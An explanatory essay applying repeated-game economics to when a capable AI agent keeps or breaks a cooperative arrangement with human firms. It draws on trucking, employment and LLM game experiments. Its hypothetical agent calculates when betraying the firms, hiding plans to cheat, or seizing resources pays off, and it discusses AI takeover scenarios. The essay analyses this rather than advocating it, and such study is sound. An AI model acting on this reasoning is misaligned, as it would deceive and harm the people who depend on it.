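# When a capable AI agent stays in a cooperative arrangement and when it leaves: participation constraints and outside options in repeated games

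## How repeated dealing sustains cooperation

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other parties choose. One of its main branches studies repeated games, in which the same parties play many times and can respond later to how the others act now. This branch explains how parties who care only about their own returns can cooperate for years without a court to enforce their promises. Economists apply it to cartels, employment, supply contracts and international agreements.

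Cooperation lasts only while each party does at least as well by continuing as by leaving. Economists call this condition the participation constraint. A party's outside option, written v, is what it gets per period after leaving. A better job offer raises a worker's outside option, so terms that used to keep the worker may no longer be enough. The same can happen with an AI agent, a software system that carries out long tasks on its own, if growing ability raises what it could earn elsewhere.

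Suppose such an agent runs logistics for a group of human firms. It earns 10 in each period it cooperates. If it betrays the firms, it earns 16 in that period, and the firms then stop dealing with it. Its outside option starts at 2 and rises as the agent becomes more capable. The units could be money, computing time or anything else that the agent's behavior tends to secure.

An AI agent can be treated as a player in a repeated game if it has goals and reasons strategically. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) attributes goals to an AI system only in the sense that its actions tend to bring about some states of the world and not others. The paper doesn't assume that the system is conscious or can feel pain or pleasure, and it points out that the law already deals with corporations, which are also goal-seeking and non-human. It does require strategic reasoning, meaning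 that the system predicts what others will do and plans accordingly. It sets aside systems that people can reliably control and systems that could reliably overpower humanity. Repeated-game reasoning is most useful for the wide range of systems in between, which have outside options but still have something to lose.

### Why a single encounter fails

The agent and the firms could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls a problem of cooperation. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect (cheat). *Cooperation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Outside Options* (Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda, 2009) uses the payoffs below, with player 1's listed first.

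| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 7, 7 | 0, 9 |
| Player 1 defects | 9, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 9 by defecting and 7 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 1 does better by defecting in both cases, so it doesn't need to guess what player 2 will do. Player 2 is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 7 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player could get 9 instead of 7 by defecting.

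Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation are usually credited with discovering the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not always defect. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

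Salib and Goldstein find the same structure at a much larger scale. Under present law an AI system is its owner's property, and an owner has good reason to switch off or reprogram a system whose goals diverge from the owner's, which gives the system reason to resist. In their model each side does best by disempowering the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. They propose letting AI systems make contracts and hold property, so that many small trades make continued dealing worth more than a victory that would end it. The model greatly simplifies the situation by treating humanity as one player and AI systems as another, but the same prospect of future trade could also hold a single agent and its client firms together.

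### Punishment and the weight on the future

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games with no set end in his early comments on Flood and Dresher's work. For games with no set end, he described a strategy now known as the grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Two players who both follow it are in equilibrium if they care enough about later rounds.

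The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.6, a payoff of 10 counts for 6 if it arrives next period and for 3.6 if it arrives the period after. A payoff of x in every period, starting now, is worth x + δx + δ²x and so on, which adds up to x/(1 − δ). δ can be below 1 because players are impatient or because the dealings may stop. In the laboratory experiments in *At-Will Relationships* (Wilson and Wu, 2016), δ was the probability, 4/5, that payment continued after each round. For an AI agent, whose owner may replace or retrain it, the chance that the dealings will stop matters at least as much as impatience.

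In the table above, with δ = 0.6, endless cooperation is worth 7/(1 − 0.6) = 17.5 to each player. A player who defects against a grim trigger gets 9 immediately and 1 in every later period, for a total value of 10.5, so defecting is no longer worthwhile. It would be worthwhile for a player with δ below 1/4, who gives future payoffs little weight.

A known final round undermines cooperation. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the second-last round, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In *Layoffs and Quits in Repeated Games*, Casas-Arce (2004) found a partial solution for games with a fixed end in which one player can dismiss and replace the other. The threat of dismissal keeps the second player cooperating. If that player can also quit, however, the threat works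 only when the player's outside option is worth little.

An agreement is self-enforcing when each party keeps it out of its own interest. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, observes that almost all contracts combine self-enforcement with external enforcement by courts or other third parties. An arrangement with an AI agent can rely much less on external enforcement. Salib and Goldstein regard contracts between people and advanced AI systems as unenforceable at best under today's law, and although a court can act against the agent's owner, it has few ways to threaten the agent itself.

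### The folk theorem

According to the folk theorem, the central result about repeated games, players who are patient enough can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. This includes the payoffs from full cooperation and from many lopsided arrangements.

The exact statement needs two definitions. Suppose that all the other players try to hold player i's payoff as low as they can, and player i responds as well as it can. The resulting payoff, m, is player i's minimax payoff, its guaranteed minimum. In the table above m is 1 for both players, because a player who faces constant defection can still defect and collect 1. A set of payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by some combination of actions, or by randomizing or alternating among several combinations. The theorem for two players then runs as follows. For every feasible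 pair of payoffs in which each player gets strictly more than its own m, there is some threshold below 1 such that, whenever δ lies between that threshold and 1, the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium with exactly those payoffs as the players' averages per period. (The average is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ.)

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) gave an early version with discounting. It covers outcomes that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the one-shot game, and after any deviation everyone plays that equilibrium forever. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended the result down to the minimax payoff, which can be lower. It also required threats to be credible, meaning that carrying out a punishment must be in the punisher's interest when the time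 comes. In its two-player proof, after any deviation each player limits the other to at most the minimax payoff for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to cooperation. If either player deviates during the punishment, it restarts. The punishment only has to last long enough to wipe out the gain from cheating.

With three or more players, the result needs an extra condition, because punishing a player may also harm the punishers, who must then expect a reward afterward. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example of a three-player game in which all three always receive the same payoff, so nobody can reward a punisher separately. No credible threat in that game can push the average payoff below 1/4, although the minimax payoff is lower. The logistics agent faces a group of firms, and each firm must find it worthwhile to help cut the agent off.

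### How an outside option raises the floor

The guaranteed payoff is the least a player will accept in a cooperative arrangement. For players who cannot leave, this minimum is m. A player who can leave also won't accept less than it would get by leaving. As Wilson and Wu explain, players should, in theory, never use an exit that pays less than m. An exit that pays more than m directly changes which payoffs a player will accept.

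Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda show how much difference this makes by giving player 1 in their table an outside option of 6 per period. With δ = 0.6, player 1 can defect, collect 9, and leave for future payoffs with a present value of 9. The total is 18, compared with 17.5 for staying, so cooperation breaks down even though 7 per period is still better than 6. If the outside option rises above 7, mutual cooperation cannot be sustained however patient the players are.

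The logistics agent's floor is v, because the firms punish it by ceasing to deal with it. When v is 2, any feasible terms that give the agent more than 2 per period are candidates for a lasting arrangement. When v reaches 6, terms that give it 3 or 5 no longer qualify, and once v passes 10, neither do the present terms, which give it 10. As v rises, the surplus (what the parties produce together beyond what they would get apart) shrinks unless their joint output also grows. The agent's share of the surplus falls from 10 − 2 = 8 per period to 10 − 6 = 4 when v reaches 6.

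An agent can depart in two ways, and they lead to different conditions. It can leave openly and collect v from then on. Staying is at least as good as that if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ v/(1 − δ),

which is the participation constraint. It reduces to 10 ≥ v, so patience plays no part in it. Or the agent can betray the firms first, take 16, and live on v afterward. Staying is at least as good as that if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + δv/(1 − δ).

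This is the no-betrayal constraint, and it is the stricter condition when v is below 16. Take δ = 0.5, which makes staying worth 20. At v = 2, leaving openly is worth 4 and betrayal 18, so the agent stays. At v = 6, leaving openly is worth only 12, but betrayal is worth 22, so the agent does better by betraying. Someone who checked only whether the agent had a better offer elsewhere would correctly find none and miss this danger. The patience required at each level of v follows from the second inequality.

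### Possible outcomes and likely ones

These results do not predict whether the parties will cooperate, because an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes and the folk theorem gives no reason to expect one over another (Rasmusen 1992). Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda prove that in their game, for any δ and any outside option between the payoffs of mutual defection and mutual cooperation, there is an equilibrium in which both players defect immediately and player 1 leaves. The constraints are therefore more informative when they fail. If the no-betrayal constraint fails, the parties cannot count on steady cooperation on those terms, whereas meeting it only makes cooperation possible.

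Punishments may also be weaker in practice than in theory. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that when a punishment hurts the punisher too, both sides have reason to call it off and start again, and a player who foresees this has less to fear from cheating. They show that in many games the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits the cooperation that players can sustain. Firms that cannot move their goods without the agent would have this reason to call off a punishment if the agent cheated.

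Experiments narrow the range of likely outcomes somewhat, at least for people. Wilson and Wu had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they saw only a noisy signal of their partner's choice and, in most versions, could end the partnership for a fixed payoff. When both partners had the same outside option, its size barely affected how often they cooperated. It did affect how they punished each other, which was by defecting within the partnership when the option was poor and by leaving when it was good. This is some evidence that cooperation does not decline smoothly as v rises, though it comes from students playing for small sums.

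The evidence is mixed on whether AI agents play repeated games as the theory assumes. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, reviews studies in which off-the-shelf language models often missed equilibrium play, and in which small changes in the prompt's wording could determine whether they cooperated. Kang then proves that, under stated conditions, agents that learn their opponents' strategies from observed play and respond nearly optimally in the long run approach a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, though not necessarily a cooperative one.

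Simulations in which one small open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, played five games against itself supported the theory. They also supported its prediction that agents that anticipate and respond to only the opponent's next move can settle into an equilibrium of the one-shot game, but generally fail to sustain cooperation that depends on future payoffs. A logistics agent that reasoned this way would take the 16 even while its outside option was still 2.

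## Calculating when leaving beats staying

Rearranging the no-betrayal constraint gives the least patience the agent needs at each level of its outside option. For the logistics agent the constraint is

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + δv/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 16(1 − δ) + δv. Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(16 − v) ≥ 6. So for any v below 16, the agent does at least as well by cooperating if

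δ ≥ 6/(16 − v).

The same condition has a form that is easier to interpret. Betrayal brings the agent 6 extra now (16 instead of 10) and costs it 10 − v in every later period. The weights on all the later periods, δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, add up to δ/(1 − δ), so the agent cooperates only if

6 ≤ (10 − v) × δ/(1 − δ).

If δ is the chance that the dealings continue after each period, δ/(1 − δ) is the average number of periods still to come. This average has to be at least 6/(10 − v), shown in the last column of the table.

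| Outside option v | Loss in each later period after betrayal | Minimum δ | Future periods needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.86 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | no number is enough |

Raising v from 2 to 6 adds 0.17 to the patience required, and raising it from 9 to 10 adds almost as much. When v is close to 10, the agent loses so little per period by betraying that only a very long future can outweigh the 6 it gains at once. Offsetting that gain takes 12 future periods at v = 9.5 and 60 at v = 9.9. At v = 10 the agent loses nothing later by betraying, so any immediate gain is enough to tempt it.

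Rearranging the formula gives the limit on how far v can safely rise for an estimated δ, which is v ≤ 16 − 6/δ. The limit is 4 when δ is 0.5, 8.5 when δ is 0.8 and about 9.7 when δ is 0.95. If δ is 0.8 and v is between 8.5 and 10, the agent has reason to cheat but not to leave openly.

The payoff of 16 from betrayal can change too. If a more capable agent could take 20 by betraying the firms, the minimum δ at v = 2 would rise from 0.43 to 0.56. Coffee sellers face a similar change. They often agree on a price months before delivery, and if the market price then rises unexpectedly, they gain more by breaking the contract and selling elsewhere. Blouin and Macchiavello, in *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, found that such rises increased defaults on fixed-price contracts but not on contracts whose price followed the market. They estimate that roughly half of the defaults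 they observed were strategic, meaning that the seller could have delivered but chose not to.

American trucking is closer to the running example. About 80 percent of full truckloads move under long-term relationships between shippers and carriers. The contract fixes a price but doesn't oblige the carrier to accept any particular load, so a carrier can turn one down whenever the spot market (the market for single loads) pays more. The shipper can respond by offering later loads to other carriers first. Harris and Nguyen (2023) studied records of individual offers in *Long-Term Relationships in the US Truckload Freight Industry* and found that carriers took less advantage of the spot market than they would have if they cared only about the current load. Among large carriers that own their trucks, doubling the volume of freight on a route, which makes the relationship worth more, raised the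 probability of accepting a load by 6.2 percentage points. The punishment for these carriers was much milder than a complete cut-off, since one refusal shortened the expected relationship by at most about five loads out of 63.5. If the firms in the running example punished their agent so lightly, it would need far more patience than the table shows.

### When the parties can shrink the task

In the running example the job has a fixed size, but real firms could respond to a rising outside option by entrusting the agent with less. An employment model in Ray (2002), *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, shows how much that helps.

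In each period an employer pays a worker w and asks for an amount of work h, which produces h units of output. The work costs the worker e(h), a cost that rises faster and faster as h grows. The worker can take the money and do nothing. The employer discovers this at the end of the period, and from then on the worker gets v per period. In averages per period, honest work is at least as good as shirking if

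w − e(h) ≥ (1 − δ)w + δv.

A higher wage makes this easier to satisfy, because the worker gives up future wages by shirking. But an employer who must not lose money can pay at most h. Setting w = h gives the condition for the most generous agreement the employer can afford:

δh − e(h) ≥ δv.

If no amount of work satisfies this inequality, no wage can sustain the relationship. If several amounts satisfy it but full effort does not, Ray shows that the best agreement for the worker uses the largest of those amounts.

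Suppose e(h) = h²/2 and δ = 0.8. Output minus the cost of effort is greatest at h = 1, where it equals 0.5. At this full effort, the left side of the condition is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is at least 0.8v as long as v is no more than 0.375. Effort therefore stays at h = 1 as the outside option rises to 0.375.

When v is between 0.375 and 0.4, the parties can sustain the agreement by reducing h. Cutting h from 1 to 0.8 lowers the value of future work, δh, by 0.16 but lowers the cost of effort by 0.18, so the worker has slightly less reason to shirk. The largest workable h is 0.93 when v = 0.39 and 0.8 when v = 0.4. Below h = 0.8, further cuts lower the value of future work by more than they lower the cost of effort, so they no longer help. When v exceeds 0.4, no agreement holds at any level of effort.

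The worker therefore goes from full effort to no agreement as its outside option rises by less than 7 percent. Just before the agreement fails, the worker is still doing four-fifths of the full job.

Ray derives the same kind of condition for lending, where a borrower may be tempted to keep a loan instead of repaying it. As the borrower's outside option improves, the amount the lender can safely lend falls, eventually to zero. Firms that entrust an AI agent with stock, money or computing time are in a similar position to the lender, because the more they hand over, the more the agent could keep.

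*Dynamic relational contracts with credit constraints* (Thomas and Worrall, 2010) studies two parties who both invest in joint production and can both seize part of the output. Their best self-enforcing agreement eventually settles into a steady phase. If they cannot sustain fully efficient investment in that phase, both invest too little and are indifferent between keeping the agreement and breaking it. If an AI agent and its client firms were in this position, the firms could not keep the agent from leaving by giving it a larger share, because they would then have reason to break the agreement themselves.

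### Failure while the relationship is still worth having

When v is just above 0.4 in Ray's model, the worker could still produce 0.5 per period net of effort, while the two parties would get only a little over 0.4 between them if they separated. Both would prefer a relationship in which the worker reliably did the job, but they can't sustain one because the surplus of less than 0.1 per period is too small to outweigh what the worker saves by shirking.

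In both the logistics example and Ray's model, cooperation holds only if the one-time gain from cheating is no more than the cheater's loss per period multiplied by δ/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.8, the multiplier is 4. At v = 0.4 and h = 0.8, the worker saves 0.32 in effort by shirking and loses 0.08 per period, so the gain exactly equals the multiplied loss. *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 1989) proved that self-enforcing employment contracts need a strictly positive surplus, but under the rule above, a positive surplus may still be too small.

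Economists have used this gap to explain why firms and workers part in recessions even when both would gain from keeping the job. In Den Haan and Sedlacek (2014), *Inefficient continuation decisions, job creation costs, and the cost of business cycles*, the employer is tempted to divert funds or otherwise exploit the worker. Suppose that a job brings in 10, the worker could get 7 elsewhere, and the employer could get 4 by misbehaving. The job is worth 3 more than separation. But the worker will stay only if paid at least 7, and the employer will behave only if left with at least 4, which adds up to 11. The worker foresees the problem and quits.

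Renegotiation doesn't solve this, because it only divides the same 10 differently. Ramey and Watson (1997) showed in *Contractual Fragility, Job Destruction, and Business Cycles* that falls in productivity can destroy valuable jobs even when the two sides can renegotiate wages without limit. The later paper uses their framework.

Den Haan and Sedlacek's simulations suggest that such losses are large. They put the cost of business cycles at 2 to 13 percent of gross domestic product, depending on the assumptions, whereas Robert Lucas's classic estimate was below a tenth of a percentage point of consumption. Much of the damage in the simulations comes from jobs that employers never create, because creating a job costs money and the job may not survive the next recession. Firms might likewise decide not to build their operations around an AI agent whose outside option will soon be good enough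 for it to leave, even if the arrangement would be profitable while it lasted.

In *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, Klein (1996) calls the market conditions under which a relationship holds together the "self-enforcing range", and argues that one party exploits the other when conditions move outside it. Good conduct inside the range is therefore weak evidence about how close conditions are to leaving it. In Ray's model, for example, the worker behaves identically at v = 0.1 and at v = 0.37.

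### When both sides know the departure date

These calculations hold v constant, but an AI agent's outside option may keep growing. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) assumes, rather than shows, that AI systems become less dependent on humans as they become more capable. The paper allows that AI systems might always depend on humans if new tasks for humans keep appearing.

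Growth in v weakens cooperation well before v reaches its limit. Suppose the logistics agent has δ = 0.8 and its outside option starts at 2 and rises by 1 per period. The agent does better by betraying the firms when v reaches 6, although the formula for a constant v puts the limit at 8.5. Betrayal gains the agent 6 immediately. Because v will be 7 in the next period, then 8, 9 and 10, the agent's later losses are only 3, 2, 1 and then nothing, which are worth 4.2 today. If v stayed at 6, the agent would lose 4 in every later period, which is worth 16 today, and it would do better by cooperating.

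If the firms can do this arithmetic too, they will stop dealing with the agent just before v reaches 6. The agent then has nothing to lose by betraying them one period earlier, at v = 5, since it will get its outside option afterward either way. The firms can foresee that as well, so they stop before v reaches 5. The same reasoning applies at 4, 3 and 2, so cooperation never starts, even though it would require a δ of only 0.43 if the outside option stayed constant at 2.

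This is the backward unravelling that a known final round causes, except that here the agent's growing ability creates the final round, rather than a rule of the game. More patience doesn't prevent it. Promising rewards after the departure date doesn't prevent it either because, as Watson explains, future payoffs motivate good conduct today only if the parties would actually deliver them when the time came.

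Cooperation among people and AI models rarely unravels as completely as the theory predicts. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models, mostly in ten-round games, and stated the number of rounds in the prompts. In the cooperation games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round, more than 54 percent of the time in every round through the ninth, and never in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, compared with a typical 10 to 20 percent for people. OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round, which is consistent with full unravelling, but it may have been defecting by habit.

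Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is the most worrying for the logistics firms, because a partner couldn't have predicted its move in the tenth round from its cooperation in the first nine. The percentages are rough, since each of the larger models in the study played only once against each of several fixed strategies. The AI companies have also released newer models since then, which may behave quite differently. Among OpenAI's models, cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's models became more cooperative. A firm that upgrades its agent therefore can't assume that the new version will treat a final period as the old one did.

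Truckers fall between these extremes, cooperating less near the end of a contract period but not stopping altogether. Harris and Nguyen found that when carriers had just learned that their contract period was about to end, the share of offered loads they accepted fell by 10 to 18 percentage points.

### When the date is uncertain

If nobody knows when the agent will leave, backward induction has no last period to start from. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, treats uncertainty about when the game ends as crucial for rational cooperation in repeated games. In the experiments of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts showed the current round number without the total. The models, which could also send each other messages, cooperated about 89 to 95 percent of the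 time through the last round. The paper corrects an earlier version that compared this behavior with the prediction for a known final round. That prediction doesn't apply when the players don't know the game's length.

Uncertainty about outside offers still reduces the weight a firm gives to future dealings with the agent. Suppose that in each period there is a probability q that the agent receives an offer worth more than 10 and leaves. A firm that gives weight δ to the next period will give only δ(1 − q) to its dealings with this agent in that period, because with probability q the agent will have left. If δ = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the effective weight is 0.72. Summed over all future periods, the weight falls from 9 times that of the current period to about 2.6 times.

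The firms are also tempted to cheat, for example by withholding the agent's payment, and the temptation is harder to resist when they expect the relationship to end sooner. A firm that expects to gain 1 per period from the relationship would forgo a one-time gain of up to 9 if there were no risk of the agent leaving, but only up to 2.6 with that risk. An agent that seems likely to leave can therefore lose its partners' cooperation even if it intends to stay.

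The agent's own condition tightens in the same way. After a betrayal, it loses 10 − v per period only until the better offer arrives, so δ(1 − q), instead of δ, must be at least 6/(16 − v). With δ = 0.8 and v = 6, the agent keeps cooperating if the chance of an offer is at most 25 percent per period. At v = 8, the limit is about 6 percent. This assumes that both sides learn of the offer at once and that the agent leaves immediately. If the agent finds out first and the offer is worth less than 16, it can stay one more period, collect the 16 from betrayal and then leave.

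An agent may also misjudge how long an arrangement will last. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the reasoning of a Gemini model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round. The model calculated that the game would last four rounds on average, when the true average is one and a third, and argued for starting with cooperation. With the payoffs in that game (5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection), cooperating with an unforgiving partner does at least as well as defecting only if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent, and here it was 25 percent. The model favored cooperation because of its arithmetic error, and a more capable model might have defected.

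### Conditions that stop the unravelling

Unravelling requires a point beyond which the agent will certainly stop cooperating. If v levels off, that point may never come. But v has to level off low enough for the no-betrayal constraint to hold at the plateau, and a plateau just below 10 is too high. With δ = 0.8, if the outside option settles at 8, an agent that cheats loses 2 per period. That loss is worth 8 today, more than the gain of 6, so cooperation can last. If the outside option settles at 9, the loss is worth only 4, so the agent will cheat at the plateau. The firms, foreseeing this, have the same reason as before to stop early. The more patient the agent is, the closer to 10 the plateau can be.

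The agent may also never reach the point where leaving beats staying if its payoff of 10 inside the arrangement rises along with v as it becomes more capable. Growth in v endangers the arrangement when it narrows the gap between v and that payoff.

Uncertainty about when the agent will leave prevents unravelling only if there is no date by which it is sure to have left. If everyone knows that it will leave within 20 periods, the 20th is a last period, and backward induction applies from there even though the agent will probably leave sooner.

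Uncertainty about the agent's motives can also help sustain cooperation. If the firms think the agent might be a kind that cooperates whatever the payoffs, a purely self-interested agent has reason to preserve that belief by cooperating until near the end of the relationship, and only then to cheat. Affonso points out that this theory, developed by the economist David Kreps and colleagues, fits the behavior of Gemini 3 Pro. The Claude models cooperated even in the final round, when they could no longer be punished, which makes the firms' belief more reasonable than if every model had defected then. But the firms' uncertainty only delays cheating by a self-interested agent.

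The threat of dismissal can sustain cooperation in Casas-Arce's games with a fixed end, but it deters the agent less as v rises. Penalizing exit or delaying the agent's pay could restore some of what the agent has to lose.

### Signs that the agent is close to leaving

One sign that leaving may beat staying is that the agent, or whoever negotiates for it, starts to demand better terms. This happened in American trucking in 2026. According to the Journal of Commerce (2026), spot rates rose above contract rates in June, and by July the average spot rate for standard trailers was $3.05 per mile, against $2.94 under contract. Spot rates had risen 49 percent in a year and contract rates 22 percent. The speed of the change surprised shippers, and one complained that carriers' requests were hard to reconcile with several years of partnership. Research described in FreightWaves' *Great expectations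 or paper rates?* found that when the market is tight and the outside option is high, suppliers are drawn away even from long-standing customers.

A party's demands are an imperfect guide to its outside option, because it may misrepresent that option. In Halac, *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, the party that promises payments to the other has an outside option that only it knows. If the other party has the bargaining power, the informed party wants to exaggerate its option to get a larger share. If the informed party has the bargaining power, it wants to understate its option so that its promises look more credible than they are, and then break them. An AI agent that knew its prospects better than the firms did could have similar incentives, so a demand for better terms might be a bluff, and a lack of demands might mean the agent plans to cheat.

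Refusals and shrinking tasks are harder to fake. An agent that starts turning down less profitable work, as truckers do when the spot market improves, may be responding to better opportunities elsewhere. In Ray's model, the parties reduce the size of the job only when full effort is no longer self-enforcing. Tasks can shrink for many other reasons, such as weak demand, so smaller tasks are most informative when the agent's outside option has recently improved.

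The drop in effort may also come late, especially with a patient agent. With the effort cost used above, the agent gives full effort until its outside option v reaches 1 − 1/(2δ), and no agreement holds once v exceeds δ/2. For δ = 0.5, effort falls gradually as v rises from 0 to 0.25. For δ = 0.9, full effort lasts until v is 0.444, and the agreement collapses at 0.45. A more patient agent stays until its outside option is higher, but the firms then see almost no decline before it leaves and have little chance to react. The firms would do better to estimate v directly, for instance from what other customers pay for similar agents, and to recalculate the threshold whenever the agent is upgraded.

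## What an agent gains by staying as it becomes more capable

So far the logistics agent has earned a fixed 10 per period by cooperating, but a real agent's payoff would change as it became more capable. That payoff comes mainly from trade, in which humans do work the agent would otherwise have to do itself, and from a good reputation, because customers offer better terms to an agent they trust.

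### Why a more capable agent might still hire humans

An agent has an obvious reason to trade with humans who can do something better than it can. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to keep some of these advantages for a while, since training data may be hard to get for certain tasks and robots may be clumsy at delicate ones. They think these advantages will probably run out eventually. Their case for trade after that rests on comparative advantage. One party has a comparative advantage over another in a task if its opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same time or resources, is lower.

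Their first example is Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour to prepare Alice's tax return and charge $300. Alice could do it herself in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in billing. Hiring Betty saves her $200, even though Betty takes twice as long.

Alice hires Betty because her own time is limited. If Alice could copy herself for free, one copy could prepare the tax return while the others kept billing clients. AI systems can copy themselves and work in parallel, so time doesn't limit them in the same way. But each copy needs chips and electricity, and when either is scarce, every task has an opportunity cost.

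Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. It is better than humans at everything, including looking after its own servers. If it is short of chips, any computing time it spends on steering repair robots is time it can't spend on primes. It can then find more primes by having people tend the servers in exchange for something that takes it little computing time to produce, such as a vaccine formula.

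The economics writer Noah Smith had already made a similar argument with dollar figures in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour's appointment and a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer. Using the AI as a doctor would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human should see the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in the appointment.

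The same reasoning lets us estimate what the logistics agent gains from trade. Its gain from each task the firms do is the computing time it saves, multiplied by the value of that time in its best other use, minus what it gives the firms in return. Suppose the firms' warehouse staff save the agent 4 units of computing time per period, each worth 2 to it elsewhere, and the agent gives up 3 in exchange. It gains 8 − 3 = 5 per period.

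The agent's gain can rise or fall as it becomes more capable. If its other work becomes three times as valuable, the gain rises to 24 − 3 = 21. But a more capable agent may also need less computing time to do the warehouse work itself. If it needs only half a unit, the staff's help saves it 3, the same amount it gives up for that help, so it gains nothing. Salib and Goldstein argue that more powerful AI systems will generally have higher opportunity costs, and so more to gain from bargains with humans. That holds only while the value of computing time rises faster than the amount needed to replace a human falls.

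Small gains can still add up to a strong reason to stay. Salib and Goldstein compare trades worth 3 each with a single all-out attack worth 5,000, and calculate that trading is worth more after 1,667 trades. They leave out discounting, which they say would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But with a discount factor of δ, endless trades worth 3 each have a present value of 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, so no number of trades would be enough for a less patient AI.

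### When humans use up what the AI is short of

Salib and Goldstein point out an important exception: an AI that is short of energy. Humans need energy to live, so if the AI can tend its servers more efficiently than people can, hiring them wastes energy. It would do better to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. An AI that is short of chips has no such reason to get rid of humans, because they don't need chips to live, and it can even pay them in energy.

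Trade therefore depends on which resource limits the AI, and that resource could change as the AI improves. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might help build fusion reactors, after which chips would become the limit again. An AI with no shortages would have no opportunity costs and no reason to trade.

Smith makes the same exception for energy but doubts that energy will be the only limit. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that other things also limit the supply of computing. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had called well-paid human work possible, not certain. He now saw the main economic danger as AI taking so much land and energy that too little is left for humans, and he favored some legal limits on data centers.

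Horses, for example, had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once motor vehicles arrived, people had more profitable uses for the city land that stables occupied and for the time spent looking after horses. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making the similar point that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people's labor is worth more than the land they live on or the sunlight they use. In the running example, the firms' position would be weaker if the agent wanted their warehouses for its own machines than if it were short only of chips.

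### Whether human work adds enough

Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that humans add something to what an AI produces. For humans to be as well off as they were before AI, they must add more than the share of resources they need. Mohseni measures the AI's independence by θ, the share of its full output that it could produce with no human contribution. If θ is 0.9, human cooperation adds the remaining tenth. An AI that doesn't care about humans would then give up at most a tenth of its resources to keep them working. If humans need 15 percent of all resources to live as well as before, no deal the AI would accept can provide that much.

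The share that humans need isn't fixed. If better technology let them live equally well on 5 percent, a deal would be possible again at the same θ. Mohseni finds that whether a deal is possible depends on the AI's independence and the humans' needs, not on capability itself. If greater capability doubles all the logistics agent's payoffs, those from staying, betraying and leaving go from 10, 16 and 2 to 20, 32 and 4. The agent has twice as much to gain by staying, but the patience it needs to resist betraying is still 0.43. The larger gains that Salib and Goldstein expect therefore don't make the arrangement more stable if the payoffs from betraying and leaving grow in proportion.

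The arrangement can also fail for humans while the AI still gains from it. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, no law of economics guarantees that there will be a job for everyone who wants one, or that jobs will pay above any particular level. If the market wage falls below what people need to live on, they can't keep working for it unless they have other income.

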